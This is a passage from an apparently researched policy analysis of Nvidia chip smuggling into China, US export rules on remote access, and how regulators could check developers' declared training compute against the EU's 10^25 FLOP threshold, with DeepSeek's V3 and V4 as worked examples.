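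Megaspeed says its business is lawful. It has hired an American law firm to carry out a "comprehensive census" of its chips, according to CNA's *Nvidia customer Megaspeed says it cooperated with US inspections* (2026). A reliable census could explain much of the 50,000-chip gap, but it would not by itself show who had been using the chips that were in place all along.

In December 2026, Reuters described 110 contracts, orders and financing agreements from 2024 and 2025 that covered $13.3 billion of Nvidia-related business connected to Megaspeed. Mediafax's *Afaceri de 13,3 miliarde de dolari cu tehnologie Nvidia* (2026), a Romanian account of the investigation, notes that the documents do not prove that anyone shipped equipment illegally to China or that Chinese companies used the chips remotely. The $13.3 billion is nearly three times the value of Megaspeed's known imports, but it includes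 orders and deposits that may not have led to deliveries.

After the Supermicro arrests, an Nvidia spokesperson called diversion "a losing proposition across the board" because Nvidia does not service or support diverted systems (Tom's Hardware, *The Super Micro AI accelerator smuggling scandal*). The company also described enforcement as rigorous and effective. It put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list in June 2025, a month after investigators asked for its sales records. More recently, it formed an export control committee (The Korea Times, *US blacklists Megaspeed cloud company linked to Nvidia scandal*, 2026). It also plans to require cloud companies outside the US to verify where their chips are, but *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (Voltgrid News, 2026) reports no start date.

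In November 2026, Bloomberg found an Nvidia Blackwell system listed as collateral for a loan to a company operating at a Shanghai data centre, as reported in The Straits Times' *Nvidia Blackwell tech used at China site tied to Alice Huang*. Shipping Blackwell chips to China has always required a US licence. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had once claimed that Blackwell systems were too big to smuggle, since a full rack holds 72 chips and can weigh more than 1,500 kilograms. The system's Taiwanese manufacturer, Gigabyte, traced the serial numbers to equipment it had sent to a customer in Malaysia in late 2025, according to Hospodářské noviny's *Tchajwanci vystopovali čipy od Nvidie v datovém centru v Šanghaji*. Gigabyte does not know how the equipment got from there to Shanghai, so even with serial numbers and the manufacturer's help, it could be traced only to its first buyer.

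### Lawful chips with unclear histories

Even a chip with a legal history can be hard to connect to a developer, and overseas rental is the clearest example. According to A&O Shearman's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2026), Chinese companies could rent restricted chips in data centres outside China until November 2026. The chips' export papers might accurately name a Malaysian data centre while the developer training on them was in Beijing.

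The Bureau of Industry and Security closed part of this gap with a rule that took effect on 19 November. Suppliers now need a licence if they know that chips will go to a data centre that gives companies with headquarters or a parent in China access to more than a set amount of computing power. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the limit as 12 million units of "total processing performance", a chip's peak speed in trillions of operations a second multiplied by the number of bits in the format. An H100 has a rating of about 15,800, so the limit is about 760 H100s, which would take more than a year to reach 10^25 FLOP at 40% utilisation. The rule does not cover smaller rentals, and data centres already above the limit have until mid-February 2027 to obtain a licence.

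The rule may also produce better records. Exporters must now keep evidence of how a foreign data centre checks its customers and their ownership, and must treat a refusal to answer as a warning sign, according to The National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). The rule also covers access through intermediaries. An AI regulator would find records of who rented the chips more useful than records of who bought them, but would still have to get those records from the exporter.

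Changes in the rules for direct sales to China have made it harder to tell from a chip's model whether it was imported legally. Nvidia designed the H20 to comply with US export limits, and China legally imported H20s equivalent to about 220,000 H100s before Washington restricted them in April 2025. Washington lifted the restriction in July. In January 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) moved licence applications for certain other chips from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review. Tom's Hardware reported that Chinese companies had begun placing preliminary orders for Nvidia's H200 by March. An H200 found in China may therefore be contraband from 2025 or a licensed import from 2026, and the two are physically identical.

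Second-hand sales also make ownership uncertain, and none of the smuggling estimates covers lawful resale. A chip's original invoice can be genuine but name a company that sold the chip years ago. In 2025, CNAS recommended that the Bureau require notice whenever a restricted chip changes owner, which would make resold chips much easier to track.

Some developers also combine Nvidia chips with Chinese ones, mainly Huawei's Ascend series. This may have been uncommon for training until recently. CNAS found that, of 22 notable models developed entirely in China by 2025 whose hardware was public, only two had used Chinese chips. The Ascend chips themselves have mixed origins. SMIC in China made some, and TSMC in Taiwan made others. US authorities were investigating TSMC over its role.

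Bookkeeping errors can distort chip counts as much as smuggling does. In April 2026, Epoch AI (2026) corrected its public data on who owns the world's AI chips because it had not subtracted Oracle's Nvidia chips from the "Other" category. The mistake had inflated the world total by about a million H100-equivalents, more than Epoch AI's central estimate of all chips smuggled into China.

### What the smuggled chips could train

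The hardware formula converts this stock into training runs. At 40% utilisation, one H100 performs about 3.1 × 10^21 operations in 90 days. About 3,250 H100s could therefore reach the EU's 10^25 threshold in that time, and about 32,500 could reach 10^26. The table shows how many such runs each stock of chips could support at once.

| Stock | H100-equivalents | 90-day runs reaching 10^25 | 90-day runs reaching 10^26 |
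|---|---|---|---|
| Supermicro servers specifically traced to China | 29,000 | 8 | 0 |
| Megaspeed's missing chips, if all were diverted | 111,000 | 34 | 3 |
| All the servers in the Supermicro case | 141,000 | 43 | 4 |
| Epoch AI's low estimate | 290,000 | 89 | 8 |
| Epoch AI's median | 660,000 | 203 | 20 |
| Epoch AI's high estimate | 1.6 million | 492 | 49 |

Epoch AI compares chips by their speed in 8-bit arithmetic, while this calculation uses the H100's 16-bit speed. This should matter little because the main Nvidia chips involved are all about twice as fast in 8-bit as in 16-bit.

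These figures measure capacity and do not show that any such run took place. A large run needs a single cluster, and much of the Chinese market is far too scattered for that. Many sellers had only dozens of chips to sell each month, and one told reporters that companies typically ordered 200 or 300 at a time. Owners may also use their chips to answer customers' queries instead of training models. Epoch AI's estimate does not connect the chips to any particular model.

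Some orders were nearly big enough on their own, though. One broker handled a $120 million order of servers containing 2,400 H100s for a single Chinese customer. Those chips would need about four months to reach 10^25 FLOP. The uncertainty in Epoch AI's estimate hardly affects the basic point, because the EU threshold is so low compared with the amounts in these cases. The figure of 3,250 H100s is about half a percent of Epoch AI's median estimate and about a ninth of what prosecutors specifically trace to China in the Supermicro case.

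## What does uncertain hardware do to a declared compute figure?

Uncertainty about where chips came from rarely stops a developer from calculating its training compute. The developer's own software has to detect each chip to send it work, so the developer can count smuggled chips as easily as lawful ones. But outsiders lose the records that other companies would normally hold, which they need to check how many chips there were and how long they ran. The other inputs to the two formulas either have nothing to do with chips or never had outside records.

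### The inputs one by one

| Input | Who else normally has a record | Effect of missing provenance |
|---|---|---|
| Number of chips (N) | Sellers, cloud companies and the chips' maker | Outsiders lose their upper limit on the count |
| Running time (L) | The cloud company, if the developer rents | Rental records may be missing; owned chips seldom had any |
| Peak speed (H) | Anyone with the maker's data sheet | None, if someone can identify the type of chip |
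| Utilisation (U) | Nobody | None |
| Active parameters (P) | Anyone, if the developer publishes the weights (the trained values of the parameters) | None |
| Training tokens (D) | Usually nobody | None |

An outsider can normally use invoices, cloud bills and the chipmaker's support logs to estimate the most compute a training run could have used, since a developer can't use more chips than it has. This limit is reliable only if the records are complete. If three suppliers each provide a third of a developer's chips and one withholds its records, the outsider's count will be a third too low, and the other two suppliers' records won't reveal the gap. Diverted chips are often missing from all the records, because the original invoice names a different buyer and Nvidia does not support the machines.

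Evidence of running time depends more on whether the developer rents or owns the chips. Cloud companies usually bill by the chip-hour, which is N multiplied by L, so a missing bill removes the evidence for both. An invoice for a purchased chip shows only the date of sale. The chip may have trained a model for a year afterward or stayed in its box, and even a lawful owner has no outside record of which.

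An H100 has the same peak speed whoever sold it. Mixed clusters are a little harder to calculate, because the European Commission's formula weights each chip type's peak speed by the number of chips. Suppose a developer lists 1,000 H100s and 1,000 A100s, but 200 of the A100s are really H100s. Correcting the list raises the average from about 645 trillion operations a second to about 713 trillion, so the error is 11%, well inside the 30% margin the Commission allows.

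Developers report their own utilisation, which usually ranges from 20% to 60%, so even a developer with flawless invoices can misstate its compute by a factor of three. Missing chip provenance adds uncertainty to a figure that was already fairly uncertain.

The architecture-based estimate needs no information about hardware. If the developer publishes the weights, anyone can count the parameters and see from the design how many are active for each token. But outsiders have to rely on the developer for the number of training tokens, because a model's weights take up the same space after one trillion tokens as after thirty trillion.

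A company that builds on someone else's model is one kind of developer that may really not know its total compute. *SLAI T-Rex* (2026), for example, covers further training of DeepSeek's V4 models on Huawei's Ascend machines. A team doing this can log its own chip use, but it depends on what DeepSeek has published for the compute used to train the original models.

### DeepSeek-V3 as a worked example

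DeepSeek, an AI company in Hangzhou, released its V3 model in December 2024 with enough detail for both formulas. It is a mixture-of-experts model with 37 billion active parameters, and DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens:

6 × 37 × 10^9 × 14.8 × 10^12 ≈ 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP

DeepSeek also declared 2.788 million chip-hours on H800s. The H800 is a version of the H100 that Nvidia made for China, with slower links between chips but the same peak speed, 989 trillion operations a second in 16-bit arithmetic. The declared hours come to about 10^10 chip-seconds, in which the chips would have performed 9.9 × 10^24 operations at full speed. If utilisation was 33%, the hardware-based estimate is also 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP.

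The 33% is the value that makes the two estimates agree, not a measurement. It can only be tested for plausibility, and it is plausible because it falls well within the usual range. A value of 5% or 90% would have meant that something in DeepSeek's account was wrong.

At the same utilisation, V3 would have reached the EU's 10^25 threshold only if training had used about 8.5 million chip-hours, three times the declared figure. DeepSeek disclosed a cluster of 2,048 chips, which would have needed 57 days for the declared hours and nearly six months for 8.5 million. Completing 8.5 million chip-hours in 57 days would have required about 6,200 chips.

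Understating the hours would not have been enough either. DeepSeek would also have had to report 14.8 trillion tokens when the true count was about 45 trillion, or the architecture-based estimate would have exposed the understatement. But the hours and the token count both come from DeepSeek. A dishonest developer could divide both by three, and the two estimates would agree as well as before.

The answer is less certain with 8-bit arithmetic, which DeepSeek used for much of V3's training. The table shows how much compute the declared chip-hours, if accurate, would provide at different levels of utilisation.

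| Utilisation | Using 16-bit peak speed | Using 8-bit peak speed |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 2.0 × 10^24 | 4.0 × 10^24 |
| 33% | 3.3 × 10^24 | 6.6 × 10^24 |
| 50% | 5.0 × 10^24 | 9.9 × 10^24 |
| 60% | 6.0 × 10^24 | 1.2 × 10^25 |

V3's actual compute is the same whichever column someone picks. If 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP is right, utilisation was 33% of the 16-bit peak, or about 17% of the 8-bit peak. But an outsider who knew only the exact chip-hours could narrow the compute no further than a sixfold range, and the top of that range is over the threshold.

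The table also suggests how useful good provenance would be. In 16-bit arithmetic, the declared hours could not reach 10^25 even at 100% utilisation. If a cloud company had confirmed the hours and the format, a regulator who was sure that there were no other chips could have ruled out a breach without learning anything about the model. With chips of uncertain origin, the regulator could never be sure that there were no others.

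### The dispute over DeepSeek's chips

In late 2025, the news site The Information alleged that DeepSeek was training its next model on 2,000 to 2,300 smuggled Nvidia Blackwell chips, according to PhoneArena's *Is China's DeepSeek using smuggled GPUs to train its next-gen AI model?* (2025). DeepSeek denied this and said it was using H800s and Huawei's Ascend 910C. Nvidia called such smuggling "far-fetched" but promised to pursue any tip.

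A senior Trump administration official told Reuters in February 2026 that DeepSeek had trained its forthcoming model on Blackwell chips, probably in a data centre in Inner Mongolia. The official also expected DeepSeek to remove technical signs that it had used American chips, according to The Straits Times' *China's DeepSeek trained AI model on Nvidia's best chip despite US ban*. The official would not explain how the US government knew this or how DeepSeek got the chips, and DeepSeek did not respond. Telegraph India's fuller version, under the same headline, adds that a Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson was "not aware of the circumstances".

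If The Information was right about the number of chips, the alleged stock was big enough to cross the 10^25 FLOP threshold. Epoch AI's conversions imply that a B200, one of the Blackwell chips in question, has the computing power of about 2.5 H100s. At 40% utilisation, 2,300 B200s would reach the threshold in about seven weeks. However, owning the chips would not prove that DeepSeek used them for a run of that size.

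### The hardware behind the models of 2026

Will DePue's *Top Chinese Frontier AI Models Carry the Fingerprint of Export-Controlled NVIDIA Blackwell* (Unemployment Labs, November 2026) provided the first public technical evidence. Before training starts, software fills a model with random values, and traces of these survive in the finished weights. DePue searched for the combination of chip and starting settings that would reproduce those traces. Chips with different numbers of processor cores leave different patterns. Among Blackwell chips, B200s and B300s have 148 cores, while GB200s and GB300s have 152.

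The method gave the right answer for all 24 models whose developers had disclosed their hardware. Because DePue tried about six trillion combinations, some would match by luck, and the best lucky match should reach about 8 sigma (a measure of how far a result stands above random variation). The strongest evidence for each of the six models that matched Blackwell ranged from 49 to 1,385 sigma. Those six came from four Chinese companies:

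| Developer | Last model matching the older Hopper generation | Models matching Blackwell | Estimated Blackwell chips (range) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | V3, December 2024 | V4-Flash, April 2026 | 1,000–1,500 (250–4,500) |
| | | V4-Pro, April 2026 | 2,000–2,500 (750–6,000) |
| Moonshot AI | Kimi K2.5, January 2026 | Kimi K3, July 2026 | 2,000–3,000 (1,000–8,000) |
| | | Kimi K3.1-Pro, November 2026 | No separate estimate; may be K3 with further training |
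| MiniMax | M2.7, April 2026 | M3, June 2026 | 500–600 (200–2,000) |
| Ant Group | Ling-3.0-flash, August 2026 | Ling-3.1-flash, October 2026 | 1,100–1,650 (400–6,500) |

Other leading Chinese developers seem not to have switched. The newest models DePue could read from Alibaba, Zhipu, Tencent, Xiaomi and StepFun all matched Hopper, the Nvidia generation that includes the H100. Meituan says it trained LongCat-2.0 entirely on specialised AI chips, and DePue found no Nvidia pattern in it.

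This is good evidence about the type of chip, but the pattern identifies only the machine that created the starting values, and a developer could in principle have moved the training elsewhere. It also can't show where the chips were or how the developer got access to them. Until November 2026 Chinese companies could generally rent such chips abroad, so a Blackwell match does not by itself establish an export offence. For Hopper models, the method can't distinguish an H800 from an H100 or H200. That distinction matters a great deal in export law, but it doesn't affect the compute formula because all three have the same peak speed.

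DePue's method can supply H in the hardware formula without invoices, but not N, L or U. DePue calculated the chip numbers in the table from each model's size and training data, assuming 35% utilisation and, for most of the models, a run of two to three months. The chip numbers are therefore not measurements of N and can't be used to check the token counts. The estimates also have wide ranges. Kimi K3's best estimate is about a tenth higher than V4-Pro's, which would put K3 slightly above 10^25 FLOP, but its range covers a factor of eight.

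V4-Pro is the most awkward case for a regulator. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) reports 49 billion active parameters and 33 trillion training tokens. The simple formula yields 9.7 × 10^24 FLOP, only 3% below the EU's threshold. Even if those figures were rounded down from 49.5 billion parameters and 33.5 trillion tokens, the total would be 9.95 × 10^24, still just under the threshold. Slightly more than a trillion extra tokens would be enough to reach it.

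That total leaves out everything after pre-training. DeepSeek trained separate specialist models in areas such as mathematics and coding, then trained a single model to imitate them all. Under the Commission's guidelines, training the specialists does not count if they are only parent models in distillation, but training the final model does. The formula also omits attention, which added about 7% for Llama 3.1 405B, although DeepSeek designed V4 so that attention needs much less compute. V4-Pro is quite likely above 10^25 once these are included. Better chip records would hardly help to settle whether it is, because a hardware-based estimate is seldom accurate to within 3%. A fuller account of the post-training would help more.

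### Hiding the chips without hiding the compute

An accurate record of the hardware used may be evidence of an export offence, but the compute figure usually isn't. If a developer trains a model with 1.5 × 10^25 FLOP on 6,000 H100s, half of them diverted, the run takes about 73 days at 40% utilisation.

To avoid questions about the diverted chips, the developer could list only the lawful ones and calculate its compute from those. This would give a false figure of 7.5 × 10^24 FLOP, which is below the threshold. Or it could declare the correct total but list only 3,000 chips. Anyone checking these figures would then calculate a utilisation of 80%, well above what training runs achieve.

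A developer with diverted chips can most easily avoid disclosing them by using the architecture-based estimate. The Commission lets developers choose their method, and this one gives the right compute figure without revealing the chips or their suppliers. If developers with diverted chips reason this way, many of them will have vague hardware records but accurate compute figures, so vague records would be weak evidence of under-reporting.

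DeepSeek's disclosures fit this pattern fairly well. For V3, it published the chip type and chip-hours along with the parameter and token counts. For V4, it again published the parameter and token counts, but the newsletter zerofuturetech, in *DeepSeek V4*, notes that the company did not say what hardware it used for pre-training. If DeepSeek had wanted to hide its compute, it could have left out the token count, which no outsider can recover from the weights. But this is only one company, and its token count is only modest evidence of candour because nobody can check it.

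A vague hardware record is stronger evidence of under-reporting when fewer honest developers have one. Suppose, for illustration, that 10% of developers under-report their compute and that 90% of those have vague hardware records. If 60% of honest developers also have vague records, finding one raises the probability that a developer under-reports from 10% to 14%. If only 10% of honest developers have them, the probability rises to 50%.

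Public vagueness about training compute is normal. Erben and colleagues note that developers rarely report the figure, and those that do often don't explain their method. A regulator asking in private should expect more detail. An American developer that bought its chips directly from Nvidia has no export offence to conceal, so its failure to produce a chip count would be considerably more suspicious than the same failure by a company with diverted chips.

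### Where the argument fails

A developer with chips to hide may also want to hide compute, and the assumption that it doesn't is the weakest step in the argument. Crossing the threshold brings more scrutiny, including of hardware. Erben and colleagues recommend that a developer notifying the Commission provide the number and specification of its chips for each phase of training. If the Commission asks for this, a developer that honestly declares 1.5 × 10^25 FLOP will soon have to explain its cluster, which it could avoid by declaring 9 × 10^24 instead.

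Developers that publish their weights have an even stronger reason to stay below the threshold. The AI Act can exempt models under a free and open-source licence from its technical documentation duties, but not if the model has systemic risk. The documentation includes training time and energy consumption. Dividing total compute by training time gives the cluster's average speed, and the energy used per operation is a clue to the chip generation. An open-weight developer using diverted Blackwells may therefore have to document these figures only once its model reaches 10^25 FLOP.

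A company that wants a reputation for efficiency also has a reason to keep its declared chip-hours low, even if every chip is legal. DeepSeek's V3 became famous partly for a reported training cost of about $6 million, which PhoneArena compares with far larger sums for GPT-4 and Claude 3. That cost is a little over $2 per declared chip-hour, so it depends on the same chip-hour count as the hardware-based compute figure. None of this is evidence that DeepSeek understated its chip-hours.

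The simple formula suits pre-training, but later work can involve reinforcement learning, discarded samples and several models running together. A developer may have to rely on chip logs for these stages, and if some of those chips are diverted, it has a reason to leave their work out. For a model as close to the threshold as V4-Pro, the omission could determine whether the declared figure crosses it. The omission might also be hard to detect, because a developer can leave out up to 23% of its compute before the true value exceeds 1.3 times the declared one. The Commission's margin covers honest errors but not deliberate omissions, and an outsider may be unable to tell them apart.

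A gap in the chip records matters most when information about the training data is also missing. A developer that withholds its suppliers' names but discloses its active parameters, its token counts for each stage and an account of its synthetic data may well be protecting itself from an export investigation. Export liability doesn't explain why a developer would also withhold the token counts. It may have a commercial reason, since developers often treat their data as a trade secret, but the regulator then lacks the inputs for either formula.

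## What can be checked without trusting the developer?

A regulator with doubts about training compute may want to check the figure a developer has declared, or to find out whether someone has trained a model above the threshold without declaring it. Erben and colleagues treat under-reporting and non-declaration as separate problems, and most kinds of evidence help much more with one than with the other. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) divides the search for undeclared runs into accounting for what the chips in known data centres were doing and looking for unknown data centres.

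Unregistered chips (chips that no seller, cloud company or regulator has on record under their real owner) make both jobs harder. How much harder depends on the type of evidence. A smuggled chip may have no accurate invoice, but it still uses electricity, and people can still test a model trained on it.

### Comparing the developer's two estimates

The easiest way to check a declared compute figure is to ask for both a hardware-based and an architecture-based estimate and compare them. Erben and colleagues would treat a gap of more than tenfold as evidence of non-compliance. Estimates made in good faith can differ by a factor of two, so a small gap proves very little.

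A tenfold tolerance is lenient, though. A developer could pass with estimates of 3 × 10^24 and 2.9 × 10^25 FLOP, one well below the EU's 10^25 threshold and the other well above it. Gaps between twofold and tenfold should prompt questions about the inputs, as Erben and colleagues also recommend.

The test could also be much stricter when the architecture-based estimate is the higher of the two. Suppose a developer assumes 40% utilisation in its hardware-based estimate. If its architecture-based estimate is 2.5 times as high, the listed chips would have had to run at 100% of their peak speed, which no training run achieves. A tenfold gap would require 400%. If a developer leaves diverted chips off its list but reports its parameters and tokens honestly, a regulator that knows the number format can therefore detect the omission long before the gap reaches tenfold.

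An architecture-based estimate that falls well below the hardware-based one is harder to interpret. If it is a tenth as large, the implied utilisation is only 4%. The developer may have understated its training data, or used the chips mostly for failed experiments and customers' queries.

Erben and colleagues concede that this comparison cannot detect fraud, because the developer supplies every input. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) describes a stronger check, in which a data centre that both sides trust repeats part of the declared training to confirm it happened. This could expose an invented token count, but the developer would have to share its code, its data and copies of the model saved during training. Baker and colleagues also list detecting code and data designed to fool such a check as an unsolved problem.

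### Electricity

A utility company or a landlord usually has its own record of how much electricity a data centre used. Epoch AI's *Estimation*, part of the documentation for its database of AI models, gives a formula for a cluster's power draw:

Power = number of chips × power per chip × server overhead × facility overhead

The server overhead covers the processors, memory and networking around the AI chips, and Epoch AI estimates that it multiplies the chips' power draw by 1.82. The facility overhead, which is mostly cooling, multiplied the total by another 1.08 in 2025. An H100 draws up to 700 watts on its own, or about 1,376 watts with both overheads.

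A regulator can work backwards from an electricity bill to chip-hours. Ten gigawatt-hours would power H100s for about 7.3 million chip-hours. That would yield 5.2 × 10^24 FLOP at 20% utilisation and 1.6 × 10^25 at 60%, so the bill alone can't establish whether the model exceeds the EU threshold of 10^25 FLOP. Newer, more efficient chips would perform more computation with the same electricity.

Energy works better as a check on figures a developer has already given. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) notes that in 2024 AI21 Labs disclosed 6 × 10^23 FLOP and between 570,000 and 760,000 kilowatt-hours for a model. If the company trained on H100s, these figures imply utilisation of 31% to 41%, which is ordinary. However, a developer may calculate its energy use from chip-hours instead of reading a meter, and the energy figure would then repeat any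 mistake in the chip-hours.

Total electricity use is also weak evidence of what the chips were doing. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) points out that climate simulation, molecular dynamics and financial modelling can produce similar power use. Researchers have therefore looked at how power use changes over time. In a large training run, all the chips calculate at once and then exchange results, about once a second, so the whole building's power use rises and falls in a regular cycle. This cycle doesn't appear when the chips are answering customers' queries.

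*Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) tests a method that tracks this cycle as it speeds up and slows down, using only a meter that takes two readings a second. The method detected at least 96% of training runs that the operator did not try to hide, with a false-alarm rate of 1%. Concealment lowered the detection rate but could greatly increase the compute needed for training.

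These results come entirely from simulated power data, since the researchers had no measurements from a real data centre. Other machinery with a similar cycle would also set off the alarm.

*Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) describes a test in which researchers recorded 23.4 hours of the current flowing into a GPU and taught a program to recognize permitted work. The program flagged at least 99.9% of the recording segments that contained training, including training the researchers had tried to disguise. But if the recording of permitted work it learns from is incomplete or corrupt, the program can miss training. A sensor on each GPU would also be much more intrusive than one meter for a building.

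Both methods detect training but don't count operations, so a regulator applying a compute threshold would still need the number of chips, the running time and the utilisation. The sensors are especially useful when chips are unregistered because they work the same way whoever sold the hardware. But someone has to know where the building is and have permission to install them.

### Cloud companies' records

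A cloud company bills by the chip-hour and may also monitor how busy its chips are and how much data passes between them. Erben and colleagues suggest that the equipment a customer rents may show the type of work, since a customer that rents tens of thousands of chips on a fast network for months is probably training a large model. They also suggest using the chip-hours to set an upper limit on the size of the run.

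A low upper limit on training compute is enough to clear a developer. Fewer than about 2.8 million H100-hours cannot supply 10^25 FLOP, even at full 16-bit speed. A higher total does not show that the model crossed the threshold, because the developer may have used the same chips for other work.

A complete set of records may be hard to assemble. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* describes monitoring by each provider as straightforward and coordination between providers as the main difficulty. Some of the largest developers own their data centres or belong to the same company as their cloud provider, so the records are hardly independent. Erben and colleagues report that around 75% of data centres are outside Europe, and suggest that developers could voluntarily ask their providers for data to support a declared figure. An honest developer would have good reason to do this, but one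 with something to hide could refuse, and under a voluntary scheme a refusal would prove nothing.

The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* describes an arrangement in which a developer would notify its government or an international body before a large training run, and the cloud company would confirm the notification before providing the chips. This would make undeclared runs on participating clouds much harder, but it would not address a developer's own chips or a provider that was itself hiding diverted hardware.

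In known data centres, operators could also show that their chips were used for other work. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* calls this compute accounting. A data centre with 20,000 H100s provides 43.2 million chip-hours in 90 days. A run of 10^25 FLOP needs about 4.7 million of them at 60% utilisation, so the operator would have to account for roughly 89% of the total to rule one out. An operator with another 5,000 unregistered H100s could account for all 43.2 million hours and still complete two such runs on the unregistered chips in the same period.

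### Know-your-customer rules

Cloud records are useful only if the regulator knows which companies to ask about. Know-your-customer rules, which Erben and colleagues compare to the EU's rules against money laundering, would give it the names of the largest customers. The information could also include each customer's owners, corporate structure and intended use of the chips. The regulator could then look for large customers that had released models in the EU without notifying the Commission.

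The United States has no general rule of this kind. The Bureau of Industry and Security's 2024 proposal has been in doubt since President Trump revoked the order behind it.

Congress has considered a bill that would let the Bureau regulate remote access to chips as well as their export. Crowell & Moring's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act To Limit Adversaries' Remote Access* (2026) reports that it passed the House in January by 369 votes to 22. The Senate had not passed it by mid-November, according to the Associated Press' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (2026). The bill will lapse unless the Senate passes it before the current Congress ends in January 2027.

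The Bureau issued its November 2026 rule on remote access without waiting for the bill. According to the Associated Press, overseas data centres that serve companies in countries including China, Russia, Iran and Cuba must now identify their end users. Legal 500's *Why BIS’s New Remote-access Rule Turns Cloud Architecture Into An Export-control Issue* (2026) adds that the Bureau can count linked data centres together, so a customer's access at one site may be only part of the relevant total.

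These checks would help an AI regulator with a fairly narrow group of developers. The licence requirement does not apply to American and European developers with no restricted parent company, though they train many of the models that compute thresholds cover. The checks show who the customers are, where they come from, and the total speed of the chips available to them, but not how many operations anyone used to train a model. The EU would also have to get the information from American suppliers or authorities.

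The rule may be changed or struck down. The Bureau is accepting comments for 60 days, and WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) raises doubts about the rule's legal basis. The Bureau had previously advised that providing computing capacity was not an export, and it had supported the remote-access bill, apparently because it believed it needed new powers. If a court agreed with that earlier view, it might strike down the whole rule, including the customer checks.

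### Maps of large clusters

Large data centres are hard to hide from satellites. Their cooling equipment usually sits outside or on the roof, next to rows of backup generators and an electrical substation. Epoch AI's *Methodology* describes how its researchers estimate computing capacity from these features.

Researchers first count the cooling units and, where visible, the fans on each one. A model built from the specifications of hundreds of cooling products converts the count into cooling capacity. At a Google site in Omaha, seven cooling towers with two fans each implied a capacity of 210.5 megawatts, almost exactly what a permit document indicated. The researchers then estimate the power available to the computers and divide it by the power each chip needs, including its share of the power for surrounding equipment, to get an approximate number of chips.

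About 80% of the power estimates fall within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. The worst mistakes come from misidentifying equipment. At Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin, the researchers mistook air-cooled condensers for cooling towers and estimated 1.5 gigawatts, which was unrealistic for a building of that size.

Estimates of compute are less certain, because the researchers usually have to guess the type of chip. They base the guess on which chips the owner recently bought, so they might assume that a new Google building contains Google's own chips. Diverted hardware makes this method unreliable, because the sales records list the wrong owner. Even a perfect estimate of a building's capacity may not show who rents it, because agreements between cloud companies and developers are often secret.

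Epoch AI estimates that its map covered 46% of the world's AI computing capacity on 3 December 2026, with a 90% range from 30% to 79%. The map concentrates on big sites, and Epoch AI warns that many data centres below 100 megawatts may be missing. A developer could cross any of the current compute thresholds in a building too small for the map to cover reliably. By Epoch AI's formula, the 3,250 H100s that could reach 10^25 FLOP in 90 days need less than 5 megawatts for their servers and networking, and the 32,500 that could reach 10^26 FLOP in the same time need about 47 megawatts.

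Official reporting could fill some of the gaps if lawmakers required it for small enough clusters. President Biden's executive order required companies to report clusters capable of more than 10^20 operations a second, or about 100,000 H100s. That is roughly 30 times as many chips as a developer needs to reach the EU threshold in 90 days. Erben and colleagues suggest that chip sellers could also disclose large sales, which would make the map more complete for lawful chips but not for those that smugglers resell.

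Erben and colleagues' argument that few companies have enough chips for a large run has become less reassuring. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) puts the world's AI computing capacity at 17.1 million H100-equivalents, enough for more than 5,000 simultaneous 90-day runs at 10^25 FLOP. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and the AI labs at Google and Meta were together probably using less than half of the world's capacity at the end of 2025. Most of the rest is probably doing ordinary work, but a regulator looking for undeclared runs can't search only the famous developers.

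The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* presents satellite images mainly as an independent check on public listings of data centres, which vary in accuracy. Baker and colleagues also treat them as a supplement to stronger methods. This seems right, because the images can show that a company has a large cluster it never mentioned, but a regulator needs other evidence to work out what the cluster did.

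### Working back from benchmark scores

Researchers can also estimate a model's training compute from how well it performs. This requires no information about the chips, so it works even if they were smuggled. Anyone with access to the model can run the tests.

When a developer discloses too little to calculate a model's training compute directly, Epoch AI estimates it from benchmark scores. For each benchmark (a standard test of ability), Epoch fits a curve to the scores of models whose compute is already known, then finds the amount of compute that matches the new model's score. It takes the median of the estimates from all available benchmarks.

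To measure the error, the researchers left out models with known training compute and estimated that compute as if the models were new. The estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average, with a 90% range from 1.1 to 5.0. Qwen-2.5 72B, a Chinese model, was trained with 7.9 × 10^24 FLOP, but the method gave 1.5 × 10^25. A regulator relying on that estimate would have wrongly concluded that the model was above the EU threshold.

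Such errors are unsurprising because scores rise slowly with compute. On GPQA Diamond, a test of difficult science questions, scores rise by about 12 percentage points for every tenfold increase in compute, according to Epoch AI's *Accuracy increases with estimated training compute*. Doubling compute therefore adds less than four points. If better training data raised a model's score by four points, the model would appear to have used twice as much compute as it did.

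Because such improvements accumulate, a curve fitted to last year's models will usually overstate the compute used to train this year's. OLMo 3.1 Think 32B has nearly 90 times fewer parameters than xAI's Grok 4 but matches it on several benchmarks. Stanford HAI attributes this to careful pruning and selection of data. Distillation can also cause the method to overstate compute.

Heavy post-training is an even bigger problem. Epoch AI does not apply the method to reasoning models such as OpenAI's o1, which use extra computation when answering. Most leading models, the ones regulators care about most, now work this way, so the method is least useful for them.

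*Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) estimates the best score that post-training could achieve from a given amount of pre-training compute, which may suit regulators better than predicting a typical score. The paper fits this upper boundary to older models and tests it on later ones. If a model scored far above the boundary for its declared compute, the developer would have either understated the compute or found a much better way to train, and the regulator could reasonably ask which.

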